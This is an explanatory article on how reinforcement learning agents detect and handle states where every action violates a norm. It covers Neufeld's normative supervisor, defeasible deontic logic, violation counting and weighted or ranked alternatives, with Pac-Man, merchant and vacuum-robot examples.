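# How safe reinforcement learning agents act and report when every action violates a norm

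## Agents, norms and states in which no action complies

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by reward and punishment. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually settles on behaviour that earns a high total. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars. An agent that works among people also has to follow norms, such as traffic law, rules on patient privacy and ordinary manners. In some states, called *normative deadlocks*, every available action breaks at least one norm, and the agent still has to choose one of them. Research on making agents follow norms mostly assumes that they always can.

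Much of the work on this problem comes from Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and a few co-authors. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a *normative supervisor* to a trained agent. This external module uses a logical reasoner to judge which actions comply with the norms, and withholds the others. Neufeld tested the supervisor on a wide range of norms in a doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024), Neufeld widened the supervisor's definition of a violation and criticised researchers on ethical reinforcement learning for seldom discussing situations where compliance is impossible.

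### The agent and its world

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set A(s) of actions available in each state s, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a taken in s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). Norms need something to refer to, so the model also carries labels. L(s) is the set of plain facts that hold in s, such as "attacked" or "at a tree". The rest of the vocabulary is short:

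- A *policy* π assigns to each state the action that the agent takes there.
- The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards if the agent takes a in s and follows its policy afterwards. A reward t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ of its size, where the discount factor γ is below 1.
- *Q-learning* corrects these values after each observed step from s to s′ by the rule Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α sets the speed of learning.

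A trained agent takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. A norm affects that choice only if somebody has written it into the reward or removed the actions that violate it from A(s). An agent trained only on a game's score will learn to break any rule if following it would lower the score.

### Norms and violations

*Regulative* norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions, usually with a condition attached. O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q holds, F(p|q) that p is forbidden when q holds, and P(p|q) that p is permitted when q holds. Forbidding p is the same as obliging not-p, so both obligations and prohibitions are violated when something obligatory is not the case. A permission cannot be violated, but it can make an exception to another norm. For example, permission to turn right at a red light when it is safe is an exception to the rule against proceeding on red.

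*Constitutive* norms define terms and have the form "in context c, x counts as y". Neufeld gives the example of a rule against violating patient privacy. The rule does not mention files, so opening file X breaks it only if a constitutive norm makes opening file X count as violating patient privacy. An agent therefore complies with or violates the whole *normative system*, which consists of the constitutive norms, the regulative norms, and some means of settling conflicts between them, such as a ranking.

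The dissertation considers only obligations that bind at every moment their condition holds, like wearing a helmet whenever you ride a bike. It leaves out obligations to do something eventually, like going shopping when your spouse asks you to. This restriction makes compliance a property of a single pair of state s and action a. Given the facts that hold in s and the fact that the agent performs a, a theorem prover can compute the set of unmet obligations, viol(s, a). Deadlines would complicate this, since a moment's inaction would not yet violate anything.

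### Two games

Neufeld and colleagues tested their supervisor on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze measures 20 by 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. The agent, Pac-Man, can move north, south, east or west, or stop. It earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the best possible score from 2170 to 1370. Without the norm, an agent that can tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones learns to hunt them. The one that Neufeld trained ate an average of 0.87 blue and 0.87 orange ghosts per game.

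Eating a ghost is not one of Pac-Man's five actions, so constitutive norms specify when an action counts as eating one. Moving north counts if a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north, and the same rule applies to the other actions, including stopping. Because the ghosts also move and Pac-Man does not know which way they will go, Neufeld and colleagues chose a cautious reading, in which any action that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as eating one.

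The other game has a travelling merchant as its agent. The merchant crosses a forest towards a market, extracts ore from rocks and wood from trees on the way, and earns rewards for what it collects and what it delivers. It has to keep moving towards the market. In the dangerous areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which often fails. Trained on reward alone, it walks in and fights. The "pacifist" normative system consists of these norms:

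- The merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
- If it is in one and bandits attack, it must negotiate.
- Under attack, unloading its inventory counts as negotiating.

Every route to the market crosses one dangerous area. The merchant can avoid a second, although the route through it is more rewarding. The pacifist merchant should therefore enter danger once, unload there, and take the less rewarding but safe route for the rest of the journey. The dissertation adds rules that count a step towards a dangerous cell as entering danger, so that the violation attaches to a choice the merchant can still make as well as to the place where it ends up.

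### Deadlock and its neighbours

Given a normative system, a state s is a normative deadlock if the set viol(s, a) is non-empty for every action a in A(s). This definition comes from Neufeld's 2024 paper, with slightly different symbols. The actions need not all break the same norm. If doing nothing is one of the actions in A(s), it also breaks a norm. The actions need not be equally bad, because one may break a single norm and another three.

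Deadlock is a property of a single state at a single moment, which distinguishes it from two broader problems. The merchant at home illustrates one of them. It is not in deadlock, because it can take a step that violates no norm, but it must keep moving and every route crosses danger, so it will eventually violate one. Checking only the current state does not reveal this.

The other problem, infeasibility, concerns totals over a whole run. A designer may assign a weight to each violation and require the expected sum to stay within a limit. One suitable total is the expected discounted number of non-compliant steps under a policy, which the 2024 paper defines. The problem is infeasible if no policy meets the limit. Infeasibility depends on all policies over the long run, so it differs from deadlock, and either can occur without the other. For the merchant, a limit of zero violations is infeasible,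 but a limit that allows one crossing is feasible even though the merchant still passes through a state where no action complies. A limit on fuel may be impossible to meet even in a world where some action complies with every norm at every step.

### How an agent gets into one

Norms can conflict. Someone who ought to be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same time will miss at least one of them. Neufeld calls this indirect conflict, as opposed to direct conflict, where the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden. Ranking the norms can prevent deadlock. Speeding is illegal, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed. If the normative system ranks that duty above the speed limit, it suspends the limit in that case and the parent violates nothing. Deadlock occurs when the system has no such ranking, or a faulty one.

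The environment can also leave an agent with no compliant action, even when no norms conflict. Vegan Pac-Man has only one regulative norm, which forbids eating ghosts, but walls and scared ghosts can together block every compliant action. In a corridor or a corner, Pac-Man has two ways out, and there may be a scared ghost on each side. The dissertation includes a proof that the only other such position is a dead end with a scared ghost right beside it, which came up once in two thousand games. Where three or more ways meet, two ghosts cannot block them all. These results depend partly on a cautious reading of "eating", which counts an action as a violation if it could end with an eaten ghost, even if it isn't sure to.

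An agent's earlier choices can also lead to a deadlock. The 2024 paper describes a self-driving car whose planned route leads to a private road that it may not enter. A supervisor would normally make it turn round, but if the street leading there is one-way, the car must either drive onto the private road or reverse illegally. The example does not consider simply stopping there, though presumably a car left standing in the street also breaks some rule. The norms are consistent, and a driver who had taken them into account would have turned off several streets earlier. The deadlock arises because the agent planned its route without them and the supervisor intervened only at the end.

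These causes overlap more than the sorting suggests. The ghosts that trap Pac-Man are edible only because Pac-Man ate a power pellet earlier, so its trap is also partly of its own making. Sorting the causes is still useful because they have different remedies. A ranking of norms resolves the birthday party case. A ranking might also determine which law the car should break, but the car needed a better route.

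A violation can look like deadlock even when a compliant action was available. In a "vegetarian" variant of the game, Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, yet it ate one blue ghost in a preliminary run of 100 games. Neufeld found no record of a violation. Pac-Man and the blue ghost had moved into a power pellet's cell at the same time. The game makes the ghost scared immediately after Pac-Man's move, and only then settles who eats whom. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so the move did not count as eating it, and at least one other action would have avoided the ghost. Neufeld compares this to someone who commits to an action they believe is permissible and whose circumstances then change. A supervisor can recognise deadlock only from the facts and norms it has, and here the ghost became scared only after the decision.

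### Contrary-to-duty obligations

Forrester's paradox, or the gentle murder paradox, involves two norms. The first is that one ought not to kill, and the second is that if one does kill, one ought to kill gently. The second is a common example of a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which comes into force when someone violates another obligation. In symbols, the primary obligation O(¬kill) is unconditional, while O(gentle|kill) applies only if there is a killing. Together, the norms should imply that an actual killer ought to kill gently, but not that gentle killing was acceptable in the first place.

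An obligation of this kind has an effect only if we keep grading behaviour after a violation. Neufeld proves this for cases where the primary obligation does not interact with other regulative norms. Fully compliant behaviour contains no killing, so the gentleness rule never applies to it, and deleting the rule would not change which behaviour counts as fully compliant.

But too much tolerance is also a problem. If obeying the follow-up obligation fully makes up for breaking the primary one, the primary one no longer constrains anyone, and a person may kill as often as they like if they do it gently. The dissertation calls this the *compensatory* reading and notes that many legal rules work that way. On the *sub-ideal* reading, the primary obligation keeps its force, and the agent should break it only when it has no choice. Gentle murder clearly calls for the sub-ideal reading, and Neufeld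 mostly treats the pacifist merchant the same way.

Neufeld worked out by hand how the merchant would behave if its possible journeys were sorted only into acceptable and unacceptable. If full compliance is required, the merchant can never leave the area around its home. If negotiation is accepted as compensation, the merchant takes the lucrative path through both dangerous areas and pays off the bandits each time. The norms were not meant to produce either behaviour.

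The merchant under attack is also in deadlock by the 2024 definition, since it is in a dangerous area whatever it does next, and so every action violates the prohibition on being there. If it unloads its goods, it violates only that prohibition. If it fights or tries to run, it also fails to negotiate, which is a second violation. A test that only sorts actions into compliant and non-compliant classes all of them as non-compliant.

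## How the agent detects that every action violates a norm

In Neufeld's systems, the normative supervisor uses logical proof to detect a deadlock, a state in which every action violates a norm. The supervisor sits between the part of the agent that works out the current state and the policy that picks an action.

### One step through the supervisor

The supervisor receives a description of the state and a list of the available actions. Two translators turn this input and the norms into a *theory*, a set of facts and rules from which other statements follow. The front-end translator writes each label in L(s) as a fact and each label missing from L(s) as a negative fact, such as "not attacked". The back-end translator writes the rules. SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover, then derives what follows from the theory, and the supervisor removes each action found to be non-compliant. The policy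 then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

The rules that Neufeld and colleagues wrote for vegan Pac-Man show how this works. Suppose Pac-Man is at cell (2, 3) in a corridor running north to south, and there is a scared ghost at (2, 4). Walls rule out east and west, so the supervisor receives three actions: north, south and stop. The theory contains three kinds of rule:

- Eating ghosts is forbidden.
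- A ghost is in range of a move if the move ends within one cell of it.
- If a scared ghost is in range of a move and eating ghosts is forbidden, the move is forbidden.

Moving north ends on the ghost's cell, and stopping leaves Pac-Man one cell away, so SPINdle derives that both are forbidden. Moving south ends two cells away, and the supervisor returns it as the only compliant action. If there is a second scared ghost at (2, 1), moving south is forbidden too. The set of compliant actions is then empty, which signals deadlock, and the supervisor uses a "lesser evil" score to choose among the forbidden actions.

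A maze has many positions, and writing a range rule for each in advance would slow the prover down. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) instead generated these rules at every step, only for the characters' current positions. The theory rarely exceeded 50 rules. On a laptop, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds to derive its conclusions, and at most 97 milliseconds.

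An empty set can also mean that the theory contradicts itself. In that case SPINdle does not return a full set of conclusions, and the supervisor treats the result as if no action complied. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in vegan Pac-Man, because the facts never contradict each other and the only norms are prohibitions.

### Rules that can give way

In classical logic, new information never cancels an earlier conclusion. Norms do not work like that, since an exception can cancel an obligation that would otherwise hold. SPINdle therefore uses *defeasible deontic logic*. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, and "defeasible" means that further information can defeat a conclusion. It has three types of rule:

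- A *strict rule*, written →, has no exceptions. If something is a sparrow, it is a bird.
- A *defeasible rule*, written ⇒, holds unless something opposes it. If something is a bird, it flies.
- A *defeater*, written ⇝, can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. If something is a penguin, we should no longer conclude that it flies.

A *superiority relation*, written >, specifies which of two conflicting rules overrides the other. The back-end translator usually turns constitutive norms into strict rules, obligations and prohibitions into defeasible rules, and permissions into defeaters. It makes obligations defeasible even when nothing conflicts with them yet, so that somebody can add an exception later without rewriting the original norm.

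An obligation O(p) is provable if it is a fact or follows from facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise it is provable if all of these conditions hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule concludes O(p), and everything that the rule requires is provable.
2. Facts and strict rules alone do not establish O(¬p).
3. Every rule for O(¬p) either requires something that is not provable or loses to a stronger rule for O(p) whose own requirements are provable.

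Neufeld and colleagues give a small example in letters, and a traffic light can stand in for them. Suppose the light is red and a police officer is waving cars through. Rule r0 is the ordinary prohibition:

r0: red ⇒ O(¬proceed)

If r0 is the only rule, proceeding is forbidden. Now add a permission in the form of a defeater:

r1: waved ⇝ O(proceed)

The prohibition is no longer provable, because r1 opposes it and no stronger rule overrides r1. Proceeding does not become obligatory, because a defeater cannot establish a conclusion, so the driver may go or wait. If r0 were strict, the defeater would have no effect and the prohibition would still hold.

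To oblige the driver to proceed, replace r1 with a defeasible rule and rank it above the prohibition:

r2: waved ⇒ O(proceed), with r2 > r0

Rule r2 supports O(proceed), and its requirement is a fact. No strict rule establishes the opposite. The only counter-argument is r0, which also applies because the light is red, but r2 outranks it, so O(proceed) is provable. Without the ranking, r0 and r2 would block each other and neither obligation would be provable.

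### Two definitions of a violation

In the 2021 system, an action violates a norm only if SPINdle can prove that the action itself is forbidden. This definition was implicit in the algorithm, and Neufeld stated it explicitly in the 2024 paper to criticise it.

Violations are harder to detect when a norm does not mention concrete actions. Suppose that breaking traffic law is forbidden and jaywalking counts as breaking it. The rule "jaywalk → break the law" only produces facts, so it cannot prove that jaywalking is forbidden. The 2021 system therefore needs another rule, which states that if breaking the law is forbidden, then jaywalking is forbidden. The Pac-Man rule about scared ghosts has the same form.

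This works for prohibitions but not for obligations. If we set aside the merchant's duty to stay out of dangerous areas and add a norm under which singing also counts as negotiating, a merchant under attack in a dangerous area must negotiate, and may do so by unloading or by singing. If we translate these norms like the jaywalking one, we get two rules. One makes unloading obligatory whenever negotiating is obligatory, and the other makes singing obligatory under the same condition.

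But the merchant can only do one thing at a time. The supervisor encodes this in *non-concurrence rules*, under which an obligation to perform one action forbids all the others. The two acceptable actions, unloading and singing, therefore conflict, because an obligation to perform either one would forbid the other. Ranking one above the other would not help, because it would forbid the lower-ranked action, which is also a good way to negotiate. Removing the non-concurrence rules would end the conflict, but SPINdle could then no longer derive that fighting is forbidden, so fighting would count as compliant.

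The 2024 definition avoids this by first assuming that the agent performs an action and then checking which obligations remain unmet. Let Th(s, a) be the theory that contains the facts of state s, the fact that the agent performs a, and the norms. A *literal* is a simple statement or its negation. The set of violations is

viol(s, a) = {¬l : Th(s, a) ⊢ O(l) and Th(s, a) ⊬ l}

where ⊢ means that a statement is provable and ⊬ that an exhaustive search finds no proof. A violation thus occurs whenever some literal l is provably obligatory and not provably the case. An action complies if its set of violations is empty.

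Constitutive norms now translate directly, as "attacked, unload → negotiate" and "sing → negotiate". If the merchant sings, or unloads when attacked, it is provable that it negotiates, so it meets the obligation. If it fights, the obligation to negotiate is still provable, but it is not provable that the merchant negotiates, so fighting is a violation.

The definition requires only that there be no proof that the obligation is met. If it required proof of the failure, it would miss the fighting merchant's violation, because no rule in this system concludes that a fighting merchant is *not* negotiating. Neufeld also does not represent violations inside the logic with a rule that concludes "violation", because a rule applies only when its requirements are provable, and the absence of a proof cannot be a requirement.

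The definition makes more work for whoever writes the norms. If a rule forbids violating patient privacy, the definition, read literally, counts a violation unless it is provable that the agent is *not* violating privacy, even if the agent opens no files. The norms therefore need a default that privacy is intact unless something counts as violating it. Neufeld's dissertation has a similar default for another merchant, which must be environmentally friendly. That merchant counts as friendly unless it does something harmful, such as deforestation.

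The 2024 definition also requires more computation if the supervisor checks every action, because each action has its own theory. A state with five actions requires five runs of SPINdle, while under the 2021 definition one run can show which of the state's actions are forbidden.

### The merchant's deadlock by hand

Now restore the duty to stay out of dangerous areas and leave out the singing. The pacifist merchant has three rules:

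- ⇒ O(¬at_danger)
- at_danger, attacked ⇒ O(negotiate)
- attacked, unload → negotiate

Suppose bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area. The facts are at_danger, attacked, and whichever action we assume.

The first rule has no preconditions, and no other rule conflicts with it, so O(¬at_danger) is provable. But at_danger is a fact, so ¬at_danger is not provable. This is one violation, which occurs whatever the merchant does.

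The second rule requires at_danger and attacked, which are both facts, so O(negotiate) is also provable for every action. The merchant meets this obligation if it unloads, because the third rule then makes "negotiate" provable. No rule makes it provable if the merchant fights or tries to escape, so those actions violate the obligation.

| Action | Duty to stay out of danger | Duty to negotiate | Violations |
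|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | violated | met | 1 |
| Fight | violated | violated | 2 |
| Try to escape | violated | violated | 2 |

Every count is above zero, so the merchant is in deadlock. Unloading has only one violation, fewer than either of the other two actions. If we bring back the norm about singing, singing also has one violation, and the supervisor would return both singing and unloading as the least bad actions.

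### Counting violations

The 2024 paper contains a short algorithm, ViolationCount, that computes these numbers. It takes the theory for one state and one action and works as follows:

1. Set the count to zero and run SPINdle on the theory.
2. For each literal l in the theory, check whether O(l) is provable and l is not.
3. If so, add 1 to the count.
4. Return the count after checking every literal.

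Because the algorithm counts literals, violating two norms that oblige the same thing counts as one violation. To test for deadlock, the supervisor runs ViolationCount for each available action and checks whether the lowest count is above zero.

SPINdle derives all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size, which is roughly the number of statements and rules in it. It runs only once per theory, so the time for a single count also grows linearly. During training, this covers only the action the agent takes, but training can involve thousands or millions of episodes with many steps in each, so calling the prover at every step takes a lot of computing time.

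Many of these calls are redundant because the same action produces the same theory, and therefore the same count, in any two states with the same labels. Before training, Neufeld's *normative filter* runs ViolationCount for each action with each possible combination of labels and stores the results in a table. The agent can then look up the number of violations without calling SPINdle.

The number of combinations doubles with each added label, so Neufeld keeps only the labels that the norms mention. The merchant's world has 38 labels, which would give about 275 billion combinations. The three pacifist norms mention only two labels, at_danger and attacked, so four combinations are enough.

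Building the filter for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. Neufeld then compared training times with and without it:

| Training episodes | With the supervisor | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 ms | 3.34 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 ms | 20.85 ms |

On average the filter cut training time by 99.54%, excluding the 484 milliseconds needed to build it. With that time included, the saving is about a third for 500 episodes and 89% for 3,000, and the filter saves time overall after roughly 330 episodes.

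These results come from one small game with very few relevant labels. In Pac-Man, the supervisor has a separate fact for each character in each cell. With 220 cells and three characters, there could be up to 660 position labels, and no computer could go through every combination. Neufeld suggests discarding combinations that don't occur in any state, which would help a great deal here because Pac-Man cannot be in two cells at once. A designer could also replace the positions with broader labels, such as "scared ghost within reach to the north". The filter must also be rebuilt whenever the norms change, whereas the supervisor can take in a new norm while the agent is running.

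### Violations that the supervisor misses

A proof of compliance is only as reliable as the facts and norms in the theory. For example, the supervisor failed to predict that the vegetarian Pac-Man would eat a blue ghost and a power pellet in one move. It received the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts were scared, and the available actions, but not the positions of the power pellets. To predict the violation, it would have needed those positions and a rule about what happens if Pac-Man reaches a pellet when a ghost is nearby.

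Neufeld and colleagues at first listed this case as one where compliance is impossible. They corrected this in the 2022 paper because Pac-Man could have avoided the ghost. They also added a norm against entering certain cells when a ghost is near.

In both games the program supplies the exact state. A robot would have to estimate its state from sensors, and Neufeld and colleagues note that in more complex applications the supervisor's reasoning will depend on how accurate such estimates are. The front-end translator makes some mistakes worse, because it turns every missing label into a negative fact. If a camera fails to pick up a pedestrian, the theory will contain the statement that there is no pedestrian.

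If constitutive norms are missing, the supervisor can misjudge whether there is a deadlock. Without the norm that singing counts as negotiating, a singing merchant appears to violate its duty to negotiate, so the supervisor may report a deadlock even though a compliant action exists. Without the norm that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy, an agent that opens the file appears compliant, so the supervisor may overlook a real deadlock.

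The supervisor can also miss a deadlock when conflicting rules are unranked. Suppose a parent driving a dying child to hospital has a duty to speed and a duty not to, both written as defeasible rules with no ranking between them. The rules block each other, so neither duty is provable and neither choice counts as a violation. The supervisor would treat either choice as permitted, even though the norms require both. Under the 2024 definition, the supervisor does detect the deadlock for the person expected at work and at a birthday party. These duties concern different things, so no rule blocks either of them and both are provable. Whichever one the person fulfils, the other remains unmet.

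## Choosing the least-violating action

When no action complies, the supervisor compares violations and returns the *least-violating* actions, those that no other available action beats under a chosen measure. The agent then follows its policy to take one of them. Neufeld's systems have used two such measures, both of which are counts that ignore how serious a violation is.

### The lesser-evil score

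The 2021 supervisor scores each available action separately. To score action a, it adds the statement O(a) to the theory, as if a were obligatory, and runs SPINdle again. Any rule that forbids a now conflicts with this statement. SPINdle keeps a log that sorts the rules into three groups:

- *Discarded* rules have conditions that do not hold.
- *Defeated* rules have conditions that hold, but something overrides them.
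- *Applied* rules have conditions that hold, and nothing overrides them.

The supervisor ignores SPINdle's conclusions and reads only the log. It leaves out the discarded rules and computes

score(a) = number of applied rules − number of defeated rules

The policy receives the action with the highest score. If several actions tie for highest, it receives all of them and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

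Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from an "economy principle" of Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed how to resolve conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Scoring the actions in a vegan Pac-Man deadlock took 45.6 milliseconds on average, about forty times as long as an ordinary check, but deadlocks were rare.

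One variant of the game adds a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Neufeld and colleagues tested this norm on a deadlock from an earlier vegan game, with one scared ghost directly east of Pac-Man and another just around a corner to the northwest. Going east, going west and stopping all counted as eating a ghost. If we count only the two norms, stopping breaks the ban on eating ghosts but obeys the obligation to stand still, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. Going east or west breaks both norms and scores −2. The only action the supervisor returned was stopping.

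The subtraction usually ranks actions the same way as counting defeated rules alone, even though it seems to let obeying one rule make up for breaking another. Suppose the same n rules apply whichever action we assume, and an action defeats d of them. Its score is then (n − d) − d = n − 2d, so the action that defeats the fewest rules scores highest. Neufeld describes the algorithm in this simpler way in the 2024 paper.

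The two descriptions differ when an action brings extra rules into force. Suppose two rules forbid action x, one rule forbids action y, and x also triggers three follow-up rules, all of which it obeys. When the supervisor assumes x, it counts four applied rules and two defeated ones, so x scores 2. When it assumes y, it counts two applied rules and one defeated one, so y scores 1. The supervisor would return x, even though x breaks more rules than y, because the score includes the follow-up rules that x itself triggered.

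### Counting violations instead of rules

Under the 2024 rule, the supervisor returns the actions with the fewest violations, |viol(s, a)|, regardless of how many norms each action obeys. The same rule covers states with compliant actions, since the lowest count is then zero. The policy again chooses among tied actions, although a designer could use values to break ties instead.

The change fixes one fault of the older score, its sensitivity to duplicate rules. Suppose one rule forbids x and another forbids y. Both actions score 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy chooses between them. If the designer then enters the rule against x a second time, perhaps because the same duty appears in two statutes, the score of x falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and that of y rises to 2 − 1 = 1. The supervisor now returns only y, even though the agent's duties haven't changed. The duplicate makes no difference under the 2024 rule,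 because the supervisor counts literals.

But the 2024 count still depends on how the designer words the norms, even when the different wordings forbid the same behaviour. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared blue ghost directly north and a scared orange ghost directly south. On the cautious reading, going north counts as eating the blue ghost, going south counts as eating the orange one, and stopping counts as eating both, because either could move onto Pac-Man's cell. If a single norm forbids eating ghosts, each action has one violation and the policy may choose any of the three. If one norm forbids eating blue ghosts and another forbids eating orange ghosts, stopping has two violations and the supervisor withholds it. The example is close to the real system, since Neufeld and colleagues wrote the vegan norm as two rules, one for each ghost.

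Counting literals can also merge violations that we might want to count separately. If the law and a personal promise both oblige someone to pay a debt, failing to pay it counts as a single violation.

The more serious fault is that all violations count equally. Killing someone adds 1 to the count, and so does failing to signal before a turn. The degree of a violation makes no difference either, so driving 5 km/h over the limit counts as much as driving 50 km/h over it.

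SPINdle's superiority relation only partly makes up for this, because it settles conflicts only between rules with opposite conclusions. It does not help an agent that is expected at work and at a birthday party at the same time, because those duties are not opposites in the logic. Even if the designer ranks the party above work, each choice counts as one violation, and the agent chooses between them based on its ordinary reward. Neufeld acknowledges this gap and suggests weighted violations as future work.

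### One example under several measures

To compare the alternatives, let vᵢ(a) be 1 if action a violates norm i and 0 if it does not.

- A *weighted sum* gives each norm a weight wᵢ. The best action has the lowest cost(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a).
- A *lexicographic ordering* ranks the norms from 1 to n. Action a beats action b if vₖ(a) < vₖ(b), where k is the highest-ranked norm on which the two actions differ.
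- A *partial order* ranks some pairs of norms and leaves other pairs unranked. Action a is at least as good as b if, for every norm on which a does worse, there is a higher-ranked norm on which a does better. It beats b if b is not also at least as good as a.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving car that is too close to stop in time. Norm A forbids injuring people, B forbids crossing a solid line, and C requires the car to signal before changing lanes. The car can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian (action x), which violates A. Or it can swerve across the line with no time to signal (action y), which violates B and C.

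| Measure | x: brake and hit | y: swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 2 | x |
| Weights 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | x |
| Weights 5, 2, 2 | 5 | 4 | y |
| A before B before C | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | y |
| A above B and C, with B and C unranked | violates A | violates B and C | y |

Counting violations is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1, and here it selects hitting the pedestrian. Weights of 3 for A and 2 each for B and C give the same result, because B and C together outweigh A. A designer could easily think that these weights put A first, since A has the largest weight. Swerving is selected only if A's weight is more than 4, the sum of the other two.

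A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ordering of norms if each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller weights, as with 4, 2 and 1. This works only if violations are all-or-nothing, because when they come in degrees, a large enough violation of a lower-priority norm can outweigh a small violation of a higher-priority one, whatever the weights.

The partial order also selects swerving, because A ranks above both of the norms on which swerving does worse. But if the car had a third option that violated only B and a fourth that violated only C, neither would rank above the other, and the policy would choose between them. If the designer had not ranked A against B, even x and y would not be comparable, and the policy could choose to hit the pedestrian.

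### Weighted sums in planning

Researchers in robotics studied weighted violations before Neufeld built the supervisor. Their methods usually plan a whole path and add up the violations along it, whereas the supervisor compares actions at a single step.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes an early method in which the designer supplies a deterministic map of the robot's possible moves, a list of rules, and a reward for satisfying each rule. The rules are written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, one rule forbids vehicles from entering an unsafe region, and another requires them to survey certain regions periodically. The algorithm finds the path that earns the most total reward, which also minimizes the reward lost to violated rules,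 without trying to plan a path for every possible subset of the rules.

In this method a path either satisfies a rule or violates it. A car that must always stay in its lane loses the whole reward as soon as it pulls out to pass a parked car. The rule then gives it no reason to pull back in, because it loses the same reward whether it spends a second or an hour in the wrong lane.

A planner can avoid this by penalizing each step on which it ignores a rule. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) calls this "weighted skipping" and notes that several earlier planners used it. One of them, from *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013), works on simplified models in which a robot moves between separate states.

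*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) extends minimum-violation planning to continuous movement. The designer supplies a model of how the vehicle moves, a goal and a set of safety rules. If the vehicle cannot reach the goal without breaking some rules, the algorithm picks which to break and minimises a measure of how unsafe the path is. The researchers tested it on a university campus, using a golf cart fitted with cameras and laser range-finders. The cart pulled out to overtake a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane, even though the road curved to the right. Without the road-safety rules, the best path to the goal would have cut through the oncoming lane.

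### A vacuum robot with four weighted norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz studied worlds where actions have uncertain results. An existing method found the policy most likely to satisfy all the norms at once. If the norms cannot all be satisfied together, that probability is zero for every policy, so the method ranks a careful policy no higher than a reckless one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent suspend norms for a price. At every step it chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending norm i for one step costs its weight wᵢ. The agent minimises the expected value of

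Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ·suspᵢ(t)

where suspᵢ(t) is 1 if it suspends norm i at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99.

They simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has up to four norms, with these weights:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
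| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Even when the cleaning norm is the only norm, the robot cannot comply fully, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then suspends the norm to recharge, since it could never clean again if the battery went flat.

In the next scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. In the meantime, it cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there.

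Broken glass does not evaporate, and it injures the person each time they walk into the room. The person has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each time step, so leaving the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums it.

In the last scenario, the robot can also warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and the chance that they are still talking by then is 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot can then leave the glass on the floor forever, for a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

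These choices are reasonable, but the last one depends on numbers that a designer could easily have set differently. If the weight of cleaning were 3, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 300, and the robot would damage itself to clean the floor even though nobody was in danger. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 instead would have the same effect, because the penalty would then be 1,000. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less than present ones.

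To use the method, the designer must also supply the norms as LTL formulas, the weights, the discount factor and the probability of every transition. Neufeld's supervisor does not need the transition probabilities. Neufeld writes that LTL has no natural way to express permissions that make exceptions, and that the method does not support constitutive norms. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for each ordinary action, and twenty would give more than a million.

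### Rankings and rulebooks

A designer can often say which of two norms matters more but not by how much. Tůmová and Reyes Castro's paper cites Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger. A lexicographic ordering needs only a ranking of the norms, so the designer doesn't have to say how many disobeyed orders are as bad as one death.

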